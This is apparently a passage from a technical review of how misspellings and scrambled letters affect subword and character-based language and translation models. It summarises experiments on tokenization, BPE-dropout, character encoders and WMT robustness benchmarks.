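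Models with the same tokenizer behaved more alike. The spread under character noise was 5.6% in one such group and 8.6% in another. But models that share a tokenizer often share an architecture too, so this comparison can't isolate the tokenizer's effect. Models with a common design can also differ in robustness. Tao and colleagues fitted a decay rate to each model's scores under character noise, and the rates ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. The five models built on BERT, an older language model, covered about half that range, from 7.21 to 8.70.

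A further experiment varied the token damage while keeping the share of replaced characters fixed. The program replaced either single characters throughout the text or blocks of up to twelve neighbouring characters. Going from single characters to blocks of twelve reduced the token-edit distance per token from 0.73 to 0.36 and the spread between models from 14.3% to 5.6%. This is good evidence that models differ more when token damage is greater. However, longer blocks also concentrate the errors in fewer words, so the experiment varied two things at once. It also explains why models differ from one another, not how much quality each of them loses.

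Tao and colleagues compared how 18 language models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, predicted the next token after clean and damaged text. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 if they have nothing in common. With 10% character noise, the divergence ranged from 0.24 to 0.36. It did not consistently fall with model size, and was 0.285 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.362 for the largest. In the models they later trained with noise, the divergence before that training averaged 0.30 under character noise and 0.17 under word dropout.

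The language models again differed more under character noise (4.8%) than under word dropout (2.0%). Keyboard typos, swapped letters and scanning software errors gave similar figures to random replacements, between 4.6% and 5.5%. However, any change in the predictions counts as damage under this divergence measure, and some changes are reasonable. For example, another typo is more likely after a passage full of typos.

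### Unfamiliar pieces and lost letters

When "the" is misspelled as "teh" and split into "t", "e", "h", the model receives a sequence of tokens that was rare or absent in its training data. The tokenizer causes this unfamiliar sequence, but not the wrong letter order, which would be a problem for any reader.

Unfamiliar pieces can do harm because a model has to learn how a word relates to its parts. Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Falling Short*, compared token vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was only 0.21 between "assignment" and its parts "assign" and "ment", and 0.13 between "import" and its parts "im" and "port". To treat a word and its parts alike, a model has to connect them in its later processing.

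Researchers can test the effect of unfamiliar pieces separately from the effect of misspelling by splitting correctly spelled words in unusual places, for instance by giving the model "t", "h", "e" instead of "the". Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Broken Tokens?* with three language models on 20 benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, reading and mathematics. In one condition they chose at random among all the splits finer than the usual one, and in the other they split the text into single characters. The models received no extra training. The table gives the average share of its usual score that each model kept.

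| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models rank in the same order as they do on ordinary accuracy. This suggests that more capable models cope better with odd splits, although three models is a small sample. Performance also fell as the splits became finer.

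Averages of this kind somewhat overstate how much performance a model retains, because a model that guesses on a multiple-choice test still keeps part of its score. On an easy science test, single characters reduced OLMo's accuracy from 85.4% to 36.4%. OLMo therefore kept 43% of its original score, but guessing among four answers would give about 25% accuracy.

Even so, Qwen lost less than a tenth of its score when the whole prompt was split in unusual ways, and typos usually affect only some of the words. Unfamiliar pieces alone therefore probably explain little of the harm misspellings do to a model like this, though they could explain a lot of it for OLMo. Chai and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4 families and found them more sensitive to changes in characters than to changes in subwords, which also suggests that the lost letters matter more than the unfamiliar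 pieces.

Smaller pieces can even help when a task depends on spelling. Splitting the prompt into single characters raised the Llama model's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%.

### Why fluent answers can hide the problem

The three models in the table had all gone through *instruction tuning*, in which a model trains on requests paired with good answers. *Base models*, which have only learned to continue text, wrote very badly after oddly split text. When Zheng and colleagues gave them requests split into single characters, at most 32% of the words in the output were among the 10,000 most common English words. One reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear", so the model had recognised a friendly request but answered it in garbled spelling. Most of the improvement over base models came with the first stage of instruction tuning.

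To find out which part of the tuning mattered, the researchers trained a small Llama base model in several ways. After ordinary tuning, about 79% of its output words were common English words. Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels also worked in place of the usual chat format. The share fell to 7% when the training examples ran the request and answer together with no separator, and to 18% when the researchers kept the format but split each answer in two and used the first part as the request. Fluent output therefore seems to depend on learning that the answer is a separate turn, which need not continue the style of the request.

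Zheng and colleagues suggest that both base and instruction-tuned models understand oddly split words but take them for misspellings. When asked to repeat such a word and correct any typos, a Llama base model succeeded in 90.8% of cases and its instruction-tuned version in 92.0%. The researchers then showed each model a correct word with an odd split next to a real misspelling of it, and asked which was misspelled. The base model chose correctly in 48.2% of cases and the instruction-tuned model in 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

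The doubled letters in the base models' output support the explanation, because they look like an attempt to continue a badly spelled text. Guessing could also mean that the models are bad at this kind of question. A fluent answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has read its input as correctly spelled.

### Training on varied splits

If unfamiliar pieces are part of the problem, one remedy is to make them familiar during training. *Subword regularisation*, which Taku Kudo introduced in 2018, splits the same word in different ways during training, but it needs a separate language model to propose the splits. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) is simpler and keeps the ordinary BPE vocabulary. Each time the tokenizer looks for a merge, it ignores each possible merge with probability *p*, usually 10%, and it stops when no merge is left.

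In the toy vocabulary above, with *p* at 10%, "the" remains three letters with probability 0.10, because the tokenizer skips the first merge and no other merge can apply. It becomes "th" and "e" with probability 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and a single token with probability 0.81. Training therefore shows the model "t", "h" and "e" as parts of a common word whose translation stays the same. After training, the tokenizer applies every merge.

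Provilkov and colleagues took translation models trained on clean text and tested them on text in which each word had a 10% chance of a missing, extra or wrong letter. The table gives BLEU scores for clean and misspelled input.

| Translation task | Standard BPE: clean → misspelled | BPE-dropout: clean → misspelled | Share of the drop avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 27.41 → 24.45 | 28.01 → 26.03 | 33% |
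| German–English | 32.69 → 29.71 | 34.19 → 32.03 | 28% |
| English–French, 4 million sentence pairs | 33.38 → 30.30 | 33.85 → 32.13 | 44% |
| English–French, 16 million sentence pairs | 34.37 → 31.23 | 34.82 → 32.94 | 40% |

BPE-dropout avoided between 28% and 44% of the drop. The method also teaches a model something about spelling, so these figures don't separate the effect of unfamiliar pieces from the effect of lost letters. In models trained with BPE-dropout, tokens with similar vectors had more letter sequences in common, which may help the model recover a word whose letters have changed. The test used synthetic errors with one edit per word and left out swaps, so it doesn't show how much the method helps with natural misspellings.

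When *p* is too high, the training text is split almost entirely into single letters, and the model can't translate text that is split the usual way. Chai and colleagues later found that BPE-dropout at moderate rates also made large language models more resistant to typos and other variations in form.

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested other ways of varying the splits in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. Random splits at test time reduced the accuracy of a Llama model with about a billion parameters by 29.8% if it had trained only on the usual splits. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on enough randomly split text, its accuracy stayed almost constant however finely they split the test questions, and it did no worse on ordinary input. The test questions concern the letters inside words, so they may be unusually sensitive to splitting.

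Putting ten solved examples with random splits into the prompt, without further training, helped less. A larger Llama model answered 80.7% of the oddly split questions correctly with these examples and 72.3% with ordinary ones, compared with 83.8% when both the examples and the questions were split as usual. These experiments changed only how the text was split, so they show a way to handle unfamiliar pieces but not how much it would help with misspellings.

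### Rare leftover tokens

Some tokens are rare in a model's training data because of how BPE builds its vocabulary. To create "include" and "including", BPE may first create "includ", which stays in the vocabulary even though it then hardly ever occurs on its own. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, classified about 4% to 10% of the English entries in six widely used tokenizers as leftovers of this kind. A typo can cause the tokenizer to produce one of them. "Assembly" is normally one token, but "asssembly" becomes "ass" and "sembly", and "sembly" rarely appears as a token in training.

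LiteToken removes these entries and splits the affected words into more common pieces, without retraining the model. Sun and colleagues tested it on 10,000 questions with errors chosen to produce leftover tokens. The errors lowered the score of the language model Qwen-3-8B by 1.78% with the original tokenizer and by 0.82% with LiteToken. The drop was smaller partly because the model scored slightly lower on the unaltered questions with LiteToken. On the misspelled questions, LiteToken raised the score only from 79.66 to 80.16, and it would presumably help less with ordinary typos, which often produce no leftover token.

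## What a misspelling does to a character encoder

A character-based model has no subword vocabulary, so a misspelling can't split a word into unfamiliar pieces. If a typist gets one letter of "translation" wrong, ten of the eleven letters reach the model unchanged. But the model's *character encoder* combines the letters into a vector for the word, and a small change in spelling can cause a large change in that vector.

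### From letters to a word vector

Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2015), in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models*, used a charCNN to replace the table of word vectors in a language model. Belinkov and Bisk put the same kind of encoder into a translation system, where it works as follows:

1. The encoder looks up a vector of 25 numbers for each letter of the word.
2. It places a *filter*, a grid of 6 × 25 weights, over the first six letters. It multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. Then it moves the filter one letter to the right and repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the word.
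3. It keeps the filter's strongest response and discards the others.
4. It does the same with 1,000 different filters. The 1,000 numbers it keeps form the word's vector.

If the letters have the vectors *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, and the filter's six columns of weights are *h*₁ to *h*₆, the response at the first position is

*f*₁ = tanh(*h*₁·*c*₁ + *h*₂·*c*₂ + … + *h*₆·*c*₆ + *b*)

where *b* is the constant and tanh is the squeezing function. The next response, *f*₂, uses *c*₂ to *c*₇. Each letter meets a different column of weights depending on its place in the window, which makes the filter sensitive to letter order.

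Kim and colleagues describe a filter as a detector for a particular sequence of letters. They expected the filters to detect meaningful parts of words, such as stems and endings, but the sequences that triggered the strongest responses generally weren't valid word parts.

### How far one error spreads

Without padding, "translation" has six windows of six letters: "transl", "ransla", "anslat", "nslati", "slatio" and "lation". The sixth letter, "l", is in all of them, while the second letter, "r", is in only two. The table shows which windows different errors leave unchanged.

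| Spelling | Error | Number of windows | Windows shared with the correct word |
|---|---|---|---|
| transkation | sixth letter replaced | 6 | none |
| teanslation | second letter replaced | 6 | anslat, nslati, slatio, lation |
| tranlsation | fifth and sixth letters swapped | 6 | none |
| transation | sixth letter missing | 5 | none |
| tanslation | second letter missing | 5 | anslat, nslati, slatio, lation |
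| transslation | "s" doubled | 7 | slatio, lation |

Deleting a letter moves every later letter one place earlier and leaves one fewer window. The shift is harmless for windows that lie entirely after the missing letter, because the encoder keeps each filter's strongest response wherever it occurs. In "tanslation", "lation" starts one place earlier than in "translation" but produces the same responses.

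A changed window may still be useful. One wrong letter changes only one of the six products in the sum, so a filter with a small weight at that position responds almost as usual. A missing letter inside a window usually does more damage because the letters after the gap are all multiplied by the wrong weights.

Real charCNNs are slightly less exposed to misspellings than the table suggests. Kim and colleagues add a symbol at each end of the word and pad short words with zeros. With the two symbols but no zeros, "translation" has eight windows. A wrong sixth letter changes six of them, and a wrong second letter changes three.

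Errors in the middle of a word still affect the most windows, and Baba and Suzuki found that the errors typists overlook tend to be in the middle. Human readers have more trouble with errors at the beginning. The number of windows affected is only a rough measure of the damage, though, because some windows matter more than others for recognising a word.

The width of the filters matters too. Kim and colleagues combined filters from one to six or seven letters wide. "Loooook" wasn't in their model's training data, but the nearest word to it was "look". Both three-letter windows of "look" ("loo" and "ook") also occur in "loooook", so the three-letter filters can still respond to them. Belinkov and Bisk used only six-letter filters, which probably made their encoder more sensitive to misspellings, although they didn't test other widths.

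### Why similar letters can give different vectors

An encoder that always gave similar vectors to similar spellings would be of little use, because many similarly spelled words have unrelated meanings. Kim and colleagues listed the nearest neighbours of several words at two stages of their model. Right after the filters, the neighbours of "while" included "chile", "whole" and "white", and those of "you" included "young" and "four". After further layers, the nearest neighbour of "you" was "we", and the neighbours of "while" now included "though".

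To predict text well, the model has to separate "while" from "white", which differ by one letter. Training on correctly spelled text teaches it to separate many such similar strings, but does almost nothing to keep "while" and "whlie" together. Grouping strings by spelling can even be a fault. Kim and colleagues count it as a clear mistake that the model placed "his" next to "hhs".

The charCNN's overlapping windows are only part of the problem. Heigold and colleagues compared the charCNN with an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a word's letters one at a time rather than in windows. When they trained both on clean text and tested them on misspelled text, the accuracy of their grammatical tags fell by similar amounts. Any differences were probably not significant.

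### Averaging the letters

One way to make an encoder tolerate jumbled letters is to remove letter order from its input. Belinkov and Bisk tried this with *meanChar*, which represents a word of *n* letters by the average of its letter vectors:

*v* = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) / *n*

The rest of the translation model is similar to the charCNN version. Swapping or scrambling a word's letters doesn't change the average of their vectors. Replacing one letter in a word of *n* letters changes one of the *n* vectors, so writing "noide" for "noise" moves the average by a fifth of the difference between the vectors for "d" and "s". Omitting a letter removes its vector and slightly increases the weight of the others.

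These are the BLEU scores of the clean-trained meanChar models, translating into English:

| Source language | Correct or scrambled text | Keyboard typos | Injected natural misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 34.26 | 4.27 | 12.58 |
| German | 27.53 | 3.34 | 9.41 |
| Czech | 3.73 | 2.06 | 3.25 |

On correct text, meanChar scored 8.3 points below the charCNN in French and 7.3 points below it in German. But fully scrambling the German text did not lower meanChar's score, while the charCNN scored only 1.02 on the scrambled text.

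More surprisingly, meanChar did worse than the charCNN on keyboard typos (3.34 against 6.40 in German), even though a typo changes a word's average character embedding only a little. It also did worse on injected natural misspellings (9.41 against 14.02).

The likely reason is that the averages of different words are also close together. "Poise" and "noide" each differ from "noise" by one letter in five, so the model has to treat a shift of that size as a possible sign of a different word. The average also doesn't record the wrong letter's position, whereas a charCNN may still have some windows that don't include that letter.

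Belinkov and Bisk suggest that Czech did badly because its word forms are more complex. Czech also had the smallest training set, with 122,000 sentences against 210,000 for German and 235,000 for French. Neither explanation shows that letter averages can't represent Czech. When Belinkov and Bisk trained meanChar on a mixture of scrambled words and keyboard typos, it scored 9.97 on scrambled Czech. This encoder represents a scrambled word and the correct one identically, and the typos should have made learning harder, so the model trained on clean text had probably learned poorly.

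### Keeping the first and last letters

Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016), in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*, designed an encoder around the "Cambridge University" meme. Their *semi-character network* gives each word a three-part vector that holds its first letter, a count of each inner letter, and its last letter. For "University", these parts hold "U", then two "i"s and one each of "n", "v", "e", "r", "s" and "t", then "y". A recurrent network reads these vectors in sentence order and chooses the correct spelling of each word from a list of 10,000.

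The network restored 98.96% of words with jumbled inner letters, while a character-based convolutional network (charCNN) trained on the same data restored 17.17%. The charCNN turned the meme's "Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" into "Cambridge Minority".

This test strongly favours the semi-character network, because every jumble of a word's inner letters gives it the same input as the correct spelling. It therefore makes no errors that it wouldn't also make on correct text. CharCNNs can also handle jumbled words better than the 17% suggests, since Belinkov and Bisk later trained charCNNs that translated them well.

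Missing letters are a fairer test. The network's accuracy was 96.70% when each word had an extra letter, but fell to 85.74% when each word lacked one inner letter. Sakaguchi and colleagues point out that a deletion destroys information, so "mss" could be "mess", "mass" or "miss". This weakness is serious for natural misspellings because omissions were the most common type in the lists Baba and Suzuki studied.

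Sakaguchi and colleagues also trained versions that ignored more of the letter order, and tested each on words jumbled to match.

| Letters whose order the network ignores | Accuracy | Examples of words it confused |
|---|---|---|
| inner letters | 98.96% | there / three, form / from |
| inner and last letters | 98.68% | being / begin, quiet / quite |
| first and inner letters | 98.12% | creditors / directors, views / wives |
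| all letters | 96.79% | center / recent, licensed / declines |

The scores fall in the same order as the reading speeds that Rayner and colleagues measured, and Sakaguchi and colleagues conclude that the network reproduces at least part of human word recognition. But the English vocabulary could produce the same order without any such resemblance, because so many English words end in "s", "e" or "d" that the last letter distinguishes words less well than the first.

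Other methods keep different amounts of letter order. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, describes a method called RoVe that gives each word three vectors, one for its first three letters, one for its last three and one for all its letters. RoVe ignores letter order within each part, so it gives "form" and "from" the same vectors. It can tell "there" from "three" because their first three letters differ. However, a wrong letter among the first or last three changes more than one of the word's vectors.

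### What ignoring letter order costs

The basic problem, as the confused pairs in the table show, is that different words become the same input. To count such collisions in English, Sperduti and Moreo alphabetically sorted the inner letters of every word in the British National Corpus. "Embedding" becomes "ebddeimng", as does every jumble of it that keeps the first and last letters in place. They found the 1,372 colliding words mentioned earlier. When they sorted all the letters, 13,904 words collided, which is about ten times as many and 1.27% of the vocabulary.

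Sperduti and Moreo conclude that collisions are rare, but they are more common in running text than in the vocabulary. The 13,904 colliding words occur 2,567 times each on average, or about 36 million times in a corpus of roughly 100 million words. More than a third of the words in a text would therefore be ambiguous, including very common ones such as "how" and "who". Keeping the first and last letters in place reduces the share to about 2.5%, which is a strong argument for the semi-character design.

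Context resolves most of the ambiguity, as the 96.58% success rate reported earlier suggests. For that test, Sperduti and Moreo used BERT, a language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. With all the letters sorted, BERT still picked the right word in 97.01% of cases.

Frequent words dominate these averages. BERT was right in 99.7% of cases for "form" and "from", but in only 47.5% for "enquire" and "Enrique" and 39.1% for "spectre" and "sceptre". A program that always chose the more common word of each pair would probably also score well, because "from" is so much more frequent than "form". BERT also had correctly spelled context, which a reader of scrambled text would not have.

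Sperduti and Moreo then trained three small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia. One learned from normal text, one from text with sorted inner letters, and one from text with all the letters sorted in every word of at least four letters. They compared the models on GLUE, a set of English tests that includes judging whether a review is favourable and whether two sentences mean the same thing. The table gives the average score and the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

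| Training text | Training steps | GLUE average | Grammar judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 500,000 | 0.712 | 0.195 |
| inner letters sorted | 500,000 | 0.675 | 0.106 |
| inner letters sorted | 2,000,000 | 0.709 | 0.138 |
| all letters sorted | 500,000 | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| all letters sorted | 2,000,000 | 0.694 | 0.083 |

With four times as much training, the model with sorted inner letters almost caught up with the normal one, while the fully sorted model didn't improve. Sperduti and Moreo infer that sorting the inner letters only disguises information, whereas sorting all the letters destroys some of it. The first claim is weaker than it looks, because they didn't give the normal model the extra training, which might have improved it too. Oddly, the fully sorted model was ahead of the one with sorted inner letters after 500,000 steps, but the differences are so small that repeated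 training runs would be needed to settle the order. All three models scored low on grammar, but the scores suggest that ignoring letter order harms grammar more than the averages show.

These models also used subword tokenizers, so they had no direct access to letters. As Sperduti and Moreo acknowledge, if "person" is one token in normal text and "peorsn" is one token in sorted text, the model learns a new token for the same word. The experiment therefore measures how much harm the collisions do rather than how well a model copes with misspellings, and none of the GLUE tests contained added typos.

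All these counts are for English, and the damage could be much greater in other languages. *HeLP* (Stein, Frost and Siegelman, 2024) explains why Hebrew readers depend on exact letter order. Most Hebrew words contain a root, usually of three consonants, and many roots use the same consonants in different orders. For example, Z.M.R. means "to sing", R.M.Z. "to hint" and Z.R.M. "to flow".

Stein and colleagues put the number of roots at about 3,000, but 22 letters allow only 2,024 combinations of three if order doesn't count, so some roots must share the same letters. Keeping the first and last letters of a word in place wouldn't always distinguish these roots, because the root can lie entirely between those letters. In "tikšoret" ("communication"), the root is K.Š.R., and the "t" at each end belongs to the pattern around it.

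Merging any set of spellings involves a similar compromise. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* describes RobEn, which assigns a word and its likely typos to a single token. Its developers measured *stability*, the tokens' resistance to typos, and *fidelity*, how much useful information the tokens preserve. Merging all words connected through shared typos made stability very high but lowered fidelity. Their final version uses groupings chosen to balance the two.

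### What the filters learn from different errors

A charCNN can also learn to ignore letter order if its training text requires it. Belinkov and Bisk wondered how their charCNN could learn to translate scrambled words when its filters are sensitive to order. They suspected that some filters had learned nearly equal weights for all six places. If *h*₁ to *h*₆ are all the same vector *h*, the sum inside a filter's response becomes

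*h*·(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₆) + *b*

and the order of the letters within the window no longer matters. In effect the filter computes an average, as meanChar does. The match is exact only within a window, though. Scrambling a long word also moves letters from one window to another, which can still change the strongest response.

To test the idea, they examined charCNNs trained on full scrambles, keyboard typos, injected natural misspellings, or a mixture of all three. For each filter and each of the 25 numbers in a letter vector, they calculated the variance of the weights across the six places, then averaged it over the 1,000 filters.

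In all three languages, the filter weights varied by far the least after training on scrambles, when they were nearly uniform. They varied most after training on keyboard typos or natural misspellings, and the mixture fell in between. Belinkov and Bisk explain that scrambled words contain no letter patterns to detect, while the other errors introduce many new ones.

The result suggests that uniform weights make a model tolerate scrambled words, but it doesn't prove it. Smaller weights would also have a lower variance, even if their pattern were just as uneven. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained on clean text, so it can't show whether training on typos made the weights more varied or barely changed them.

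The mixture is the hardest case to interpret. Belinkov and Bisk speculate that different filters specialise in different errors, but an intermediate average could equally mean that every filter is a compromise between them. Removing the most uniform filters from the model trained on the mixture would be a more direct test. If those filters help the model tolerate scrambled words, its score on scrambled text should fall much further than its score on keyboard typos.

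## How far translation quality falls

Belinkov and Bisk measured how misspellings affect translation by using systems trained on clean text to translate TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. They altered the test sentences in five ways: swapping adjacent letters, scrambling the middle letters of a word, scrambling all its letters, adding keyboard typos and inserting natural misspellings.

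The paper compares its own charCNN, which writes its translation word by word, with two ready-made systems. Char2char reads and writes single characters and never divides the text into words. Nematus reads BPE tokens. The table gives BLEU scores for German. For French, the paper tests only the charCNN.

| System | Correct text | Adjacent swaps | Keyboard typos | Full scrambles | Injected natural misspellings |
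|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 | 14.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 10.68 |

Keyboard typos change one letter per word, yet they lower Nematus's score by 98% and the charCNN's by 82%. Natural misspellings lower the three systems' scores by 58% to 69% in German and by 56% to 61% in French and Czech.

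The systems also failed in different ways. Nematus copied most of the jumbled German passage about Cambridge into its output unchanged. Char2char kept repeating a phrase about "the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten". The charCNN wrote mostly real English words, including "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling". This is only one passage, but the charCNN's kind of failure seems the most likely to mislead, because even a reader who knows no German can see that "Buhcstbaen" has not been translated.

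### Why the natural errors look mild

All three systems did best on natural misspellings, but that test also changed the fewest words, only 40% to 51%. Keyboard typos and full scrambles changed every word, and swaps changed all but the shortest.

A rough calculation can correct for this. Suppose a share *s* of the words is translated as well as before, the rest are wrong, and the errors are independent. A sequence of *n* words is then unaffected with probability *sⁿ*. BLEU combines sequences of one to four words, so it falls to *s*^((1+2+3+4)/4), or *s*^2.5, of its value on correct text. The charCNN kept 40% of its German score on natural misspellings, which gives an *s* of 0.70. By this estimate, about 30% of the words were translated wrongly when 40% were misspelled, or 76 for every 100 misspelled words. The table gives the same estimate for the other cases.

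| Words lost per 100 misspelled (estimate) | German, natural | German, keyboard | Czech, natural | Czech, keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 76 | 49 | 61 | 40 |
| char2char | 73 | 60 | 54 | 58 |
| Nematus | 93 | 80 | 60 | 70 |

By this estimate, a natural misspelling did more harm than a keyboard typo in German, while the Czech results are mixed. The estimate probably overstates the harm from natural misspellings, because a misspelled word can also worsen the translation of correct words near it, and the keyboard test left no correct words nearby. We therefore can't conclude from the estimate that natural misspellings are more harmful, or from the raw scores that they are less harmful.

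A better comparison would use the same error rate for each kind of error. Belinkov and Bisk did vary the share of German words altered by full scrambles, letter swaps or natural misspellings. They found that translation quality from char2char and Nematus fell substantially even at low rates.

The table of BLEU scores is also a poor test of characters against subwords. The charCNN was trained on TED talks, the same kind of text as the test, while the other two systems were trained on different data. The three systems' designs also differ in much more than the input unit. The ranking depends on the type of error, too. In Czech, Nematus had the lowest score on keyboard typos (1.41, against 7.13 for the charCNN) but the highest on natural misspellings (11.88, against 10.20).

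### Reddit comments

Online posts keep people's errors in context, but they also contain much else that is hard to translate. *MTNT* (Michel and Neubig, 2018) contains Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese, with professional translations. Its test sets have about 1,000 sentences for each direction between English and the other two languages.

The researchers selected comments for unusual text. In English and French, a program kept only comments with at least one word missing from a large collection of clean text. In all three languages, a comment also needed a line to which a language model trained on the clean text gave a lower probability than it gave 99% of clean sentences. The researchers then removed the most extreme comments, such as pictures made of punctuation marks, but the test sets probably still contain more errors than Reddit as a whole.

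Michel and Neubig counted some of the noise with spelling checkers, grammar checkers and word lists. The table gives the number of cases per 100 words.

| Text | Spelling | Grammar | Emojis | Profanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| English discussions of news | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| English Reddit comments | 2.18 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| French Reddit comments | 4.60 | 1.46 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
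| Japanese Reddit comments | 0.27 | 1.53 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The French spelling figure is too high because the checker seems to have counted proper names as errors. It found 2.78 errors per 100 words even in French news. A different checker found about one misspelled word in 46 in the English text, a far smaller share than in Belinkov and Bisk's tests.

Michel and Neubig trained a BPE model on parliamentary debates and news commentary to translate English into French. It scored 33.03 BLEU on discussions of news but only 21.77 on the Reddit comments. Misspellings can explain only a small part of that gap, because even if the model mistranslated every misspelled word, the calculation above predicts a loss of about 5%, or less than 2 of the 11 points. The test sets also contain different sentences, so one may be harder than the other.

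Style seems to matter more. The model wrote "I do not" where the translators had "I don't", and used the formal French "votre" too often and the informal "tu" too rarely. After further training on about 36,000 translated Reddit comments, its score rose to 29.73.

Michel and Neubig stress that the model still failed on very noisy sentences, but their examples contain few ordinary typos. When translating from French into English, it turned the Reddit term "upvotes" into "Yupvoots" and, even after the extra training, turned "noël" (Christmas) into "no", an unknown symbol and "l". Both source words are spelled correctly, apart from the missing capital in "noël".

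### What the WMT robustness tasks measured

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, held a competition on this kind of text in 2019. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2019) reports 23 entries from 11 teams, tested on new Reddit comments selected in the same way. The winning system, from Naver Labs Europe, scored 41.39 on English into French, compared with a baseline of 22.1, and 47.93 on French into English, compared with 25.6.

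Much of this progress came from better translation models in general. A large transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) from Charles University in Prague scored more than 10 points above the baseline before it was trained on any Reddit text. Naver Labs gained more than 5 points by removing bad sentence pairs from its training data. It also added misspellings to the training text, but didn't report how much they helped.

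When Li and colleagues compared the best entries, the winner did particularly well on words that were rare or absent in the Reddit training data and on words in capitals. The entries also differed on emojis, unusual punctuation and colloquial expressions. None of the scores covers misspelled words separately, so an entry could win by a wide margin without handling typos any better. The organisers suggested that later competitions control the type of noise.

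The second competition, described in *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Specia, Li and colleagues, 2020), moved further from spelling and tested whether systems could translate unfamiliar kinds of text. Professional translators rated the output and marked "catastrophic" errors, such as a reversed negation or an added insult, which change the meaning in a way that could have serious consequences.

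| Source text | Machine translations with a catastrophic error | Human reference translations with one |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, chosen to be difficult and often abusive | 49–76% | 23% |
| Reddit comments | 36–51% | 16–18% |
| Sentences from a collection of speech recordings | 6–15% | 4% |

The figures for human translations suggest that the raters marked too many errors. Specia and colleagues suspect that some raters counted an insult as an error even when the original contained it. The most common error category was "other", which the guidelines didn't define clearly. Wrong names, reversed sentiment and added abuse accounted for many of the remaining errors. A misspelling could cause any of these, but so could slang or an unfamiliar topic. The figures show that translating user text was risky in 2020, but they don't measure how much of the risk came from spelling.

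### Character models on French social media

Character-based models should do well on user text if misspellings are its main difficulty and these models handle them better. Rosales Núñez, Wisniewski and Seddah (2021) tested this in *Noisy UGC Translation at the Character Level*, using French Reddit comments and posts from Facebook, Twitter and a health forum. Unlike Belinkov and Bisk, they trained all their systems on the same data. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English by systems trained on film and television subtitles. For the charCNN and the recurrent BPE model, the scores are for output in which unknown symbols have been replaced with the matching source words.

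| Model | Subtitles | News | Reddit | Other social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE transformer | 31.4 | 26.7 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| BPE recurrent network | 28.2 | 24.5 | 28.5 | 26.1 |
| char2char | 26.3 | 17.8 | 25.7 | 23.8 |
| charCNN | 23.9 | 14.6 | 20.2 | 18.6 |

Both BPE models beat both character-based models on every test set, which led Rosales Núñez and colleagues to question whether character-based models learn robust word representations. But these scores don't show that user text hurts char2char more than it hurts the transformer. Char2char is the weaker translation system overall, trailing the transformer by 5.1 points on subtitles and 8.9 on news, which are both edited text, but by only 2.6 on Reddit comments and 3.7 on the other posts.

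Char2char did less well when the models were trained on standard translation data instead of subtitles. It reached 66% of the transformer's score on both news and Reddit, but only 46% on the other social media posts.

To find the causes, the researchers labelled the unusual features in each model's 100 best and 100 worst translations. Names and inconsistent capitals stood out in the worst ones, and both affected char2char more than the transformer. Char2char translated the game title "Flappy Bird" correctly but turned the lowercase "flappy bird" into "flappe bird". It also changed the username "Cllaude468" to "Claudea64666". The reference translations of the social media posts contain 345 hash signs, while the transformer produced 105 and char2char 8.

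Missing accents and repeated letters, as in "nuuul" for "nul", were less common in char2char's worst translations than in the transformer's. This is the analysis's only sign of the advantage one might expect from reading characters. The evidence is weak because the researchers compared only the extremes and each model had its own set of sentences.

Character-based models have their own problem with unknown characters. Char2char keeps a fixed list of characters and replaces all others, including many emojis, with the same unknown symbol. A single unknown symbol often damaged the rest of the translation too. Rosales Núñez and colleagues confirmed this by training char2char to copy random strings. It scored 92.9 BLEU on characters from its training data but only 54.5 on a test that included hundreds of new ones.

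The remedy was to shorten the character list, so that rare characters also became the unknown symbol and the model learned to handle it. On a second pair of test sets, cutting the list from 300 characters to 70 or 75 reduced the transformer's lead from 4.1 points to 1.0 on Reddit comments and from 1.2 to 0.3 on other posts. These results slightly overstate the method's benefit, since the best list length differed between the sets.

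### Larger models

The systems described so far are small by current standards. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) compared newer small models with much larger ones. The OPUS models are transformers that each translate one language pair. NLLB covers 202 languages. Tower is a language model adapted for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general language model from OpenAI. As far as is known, the developers of OPUS, NLLB and Tower took no specific steps to make them robust to typos.

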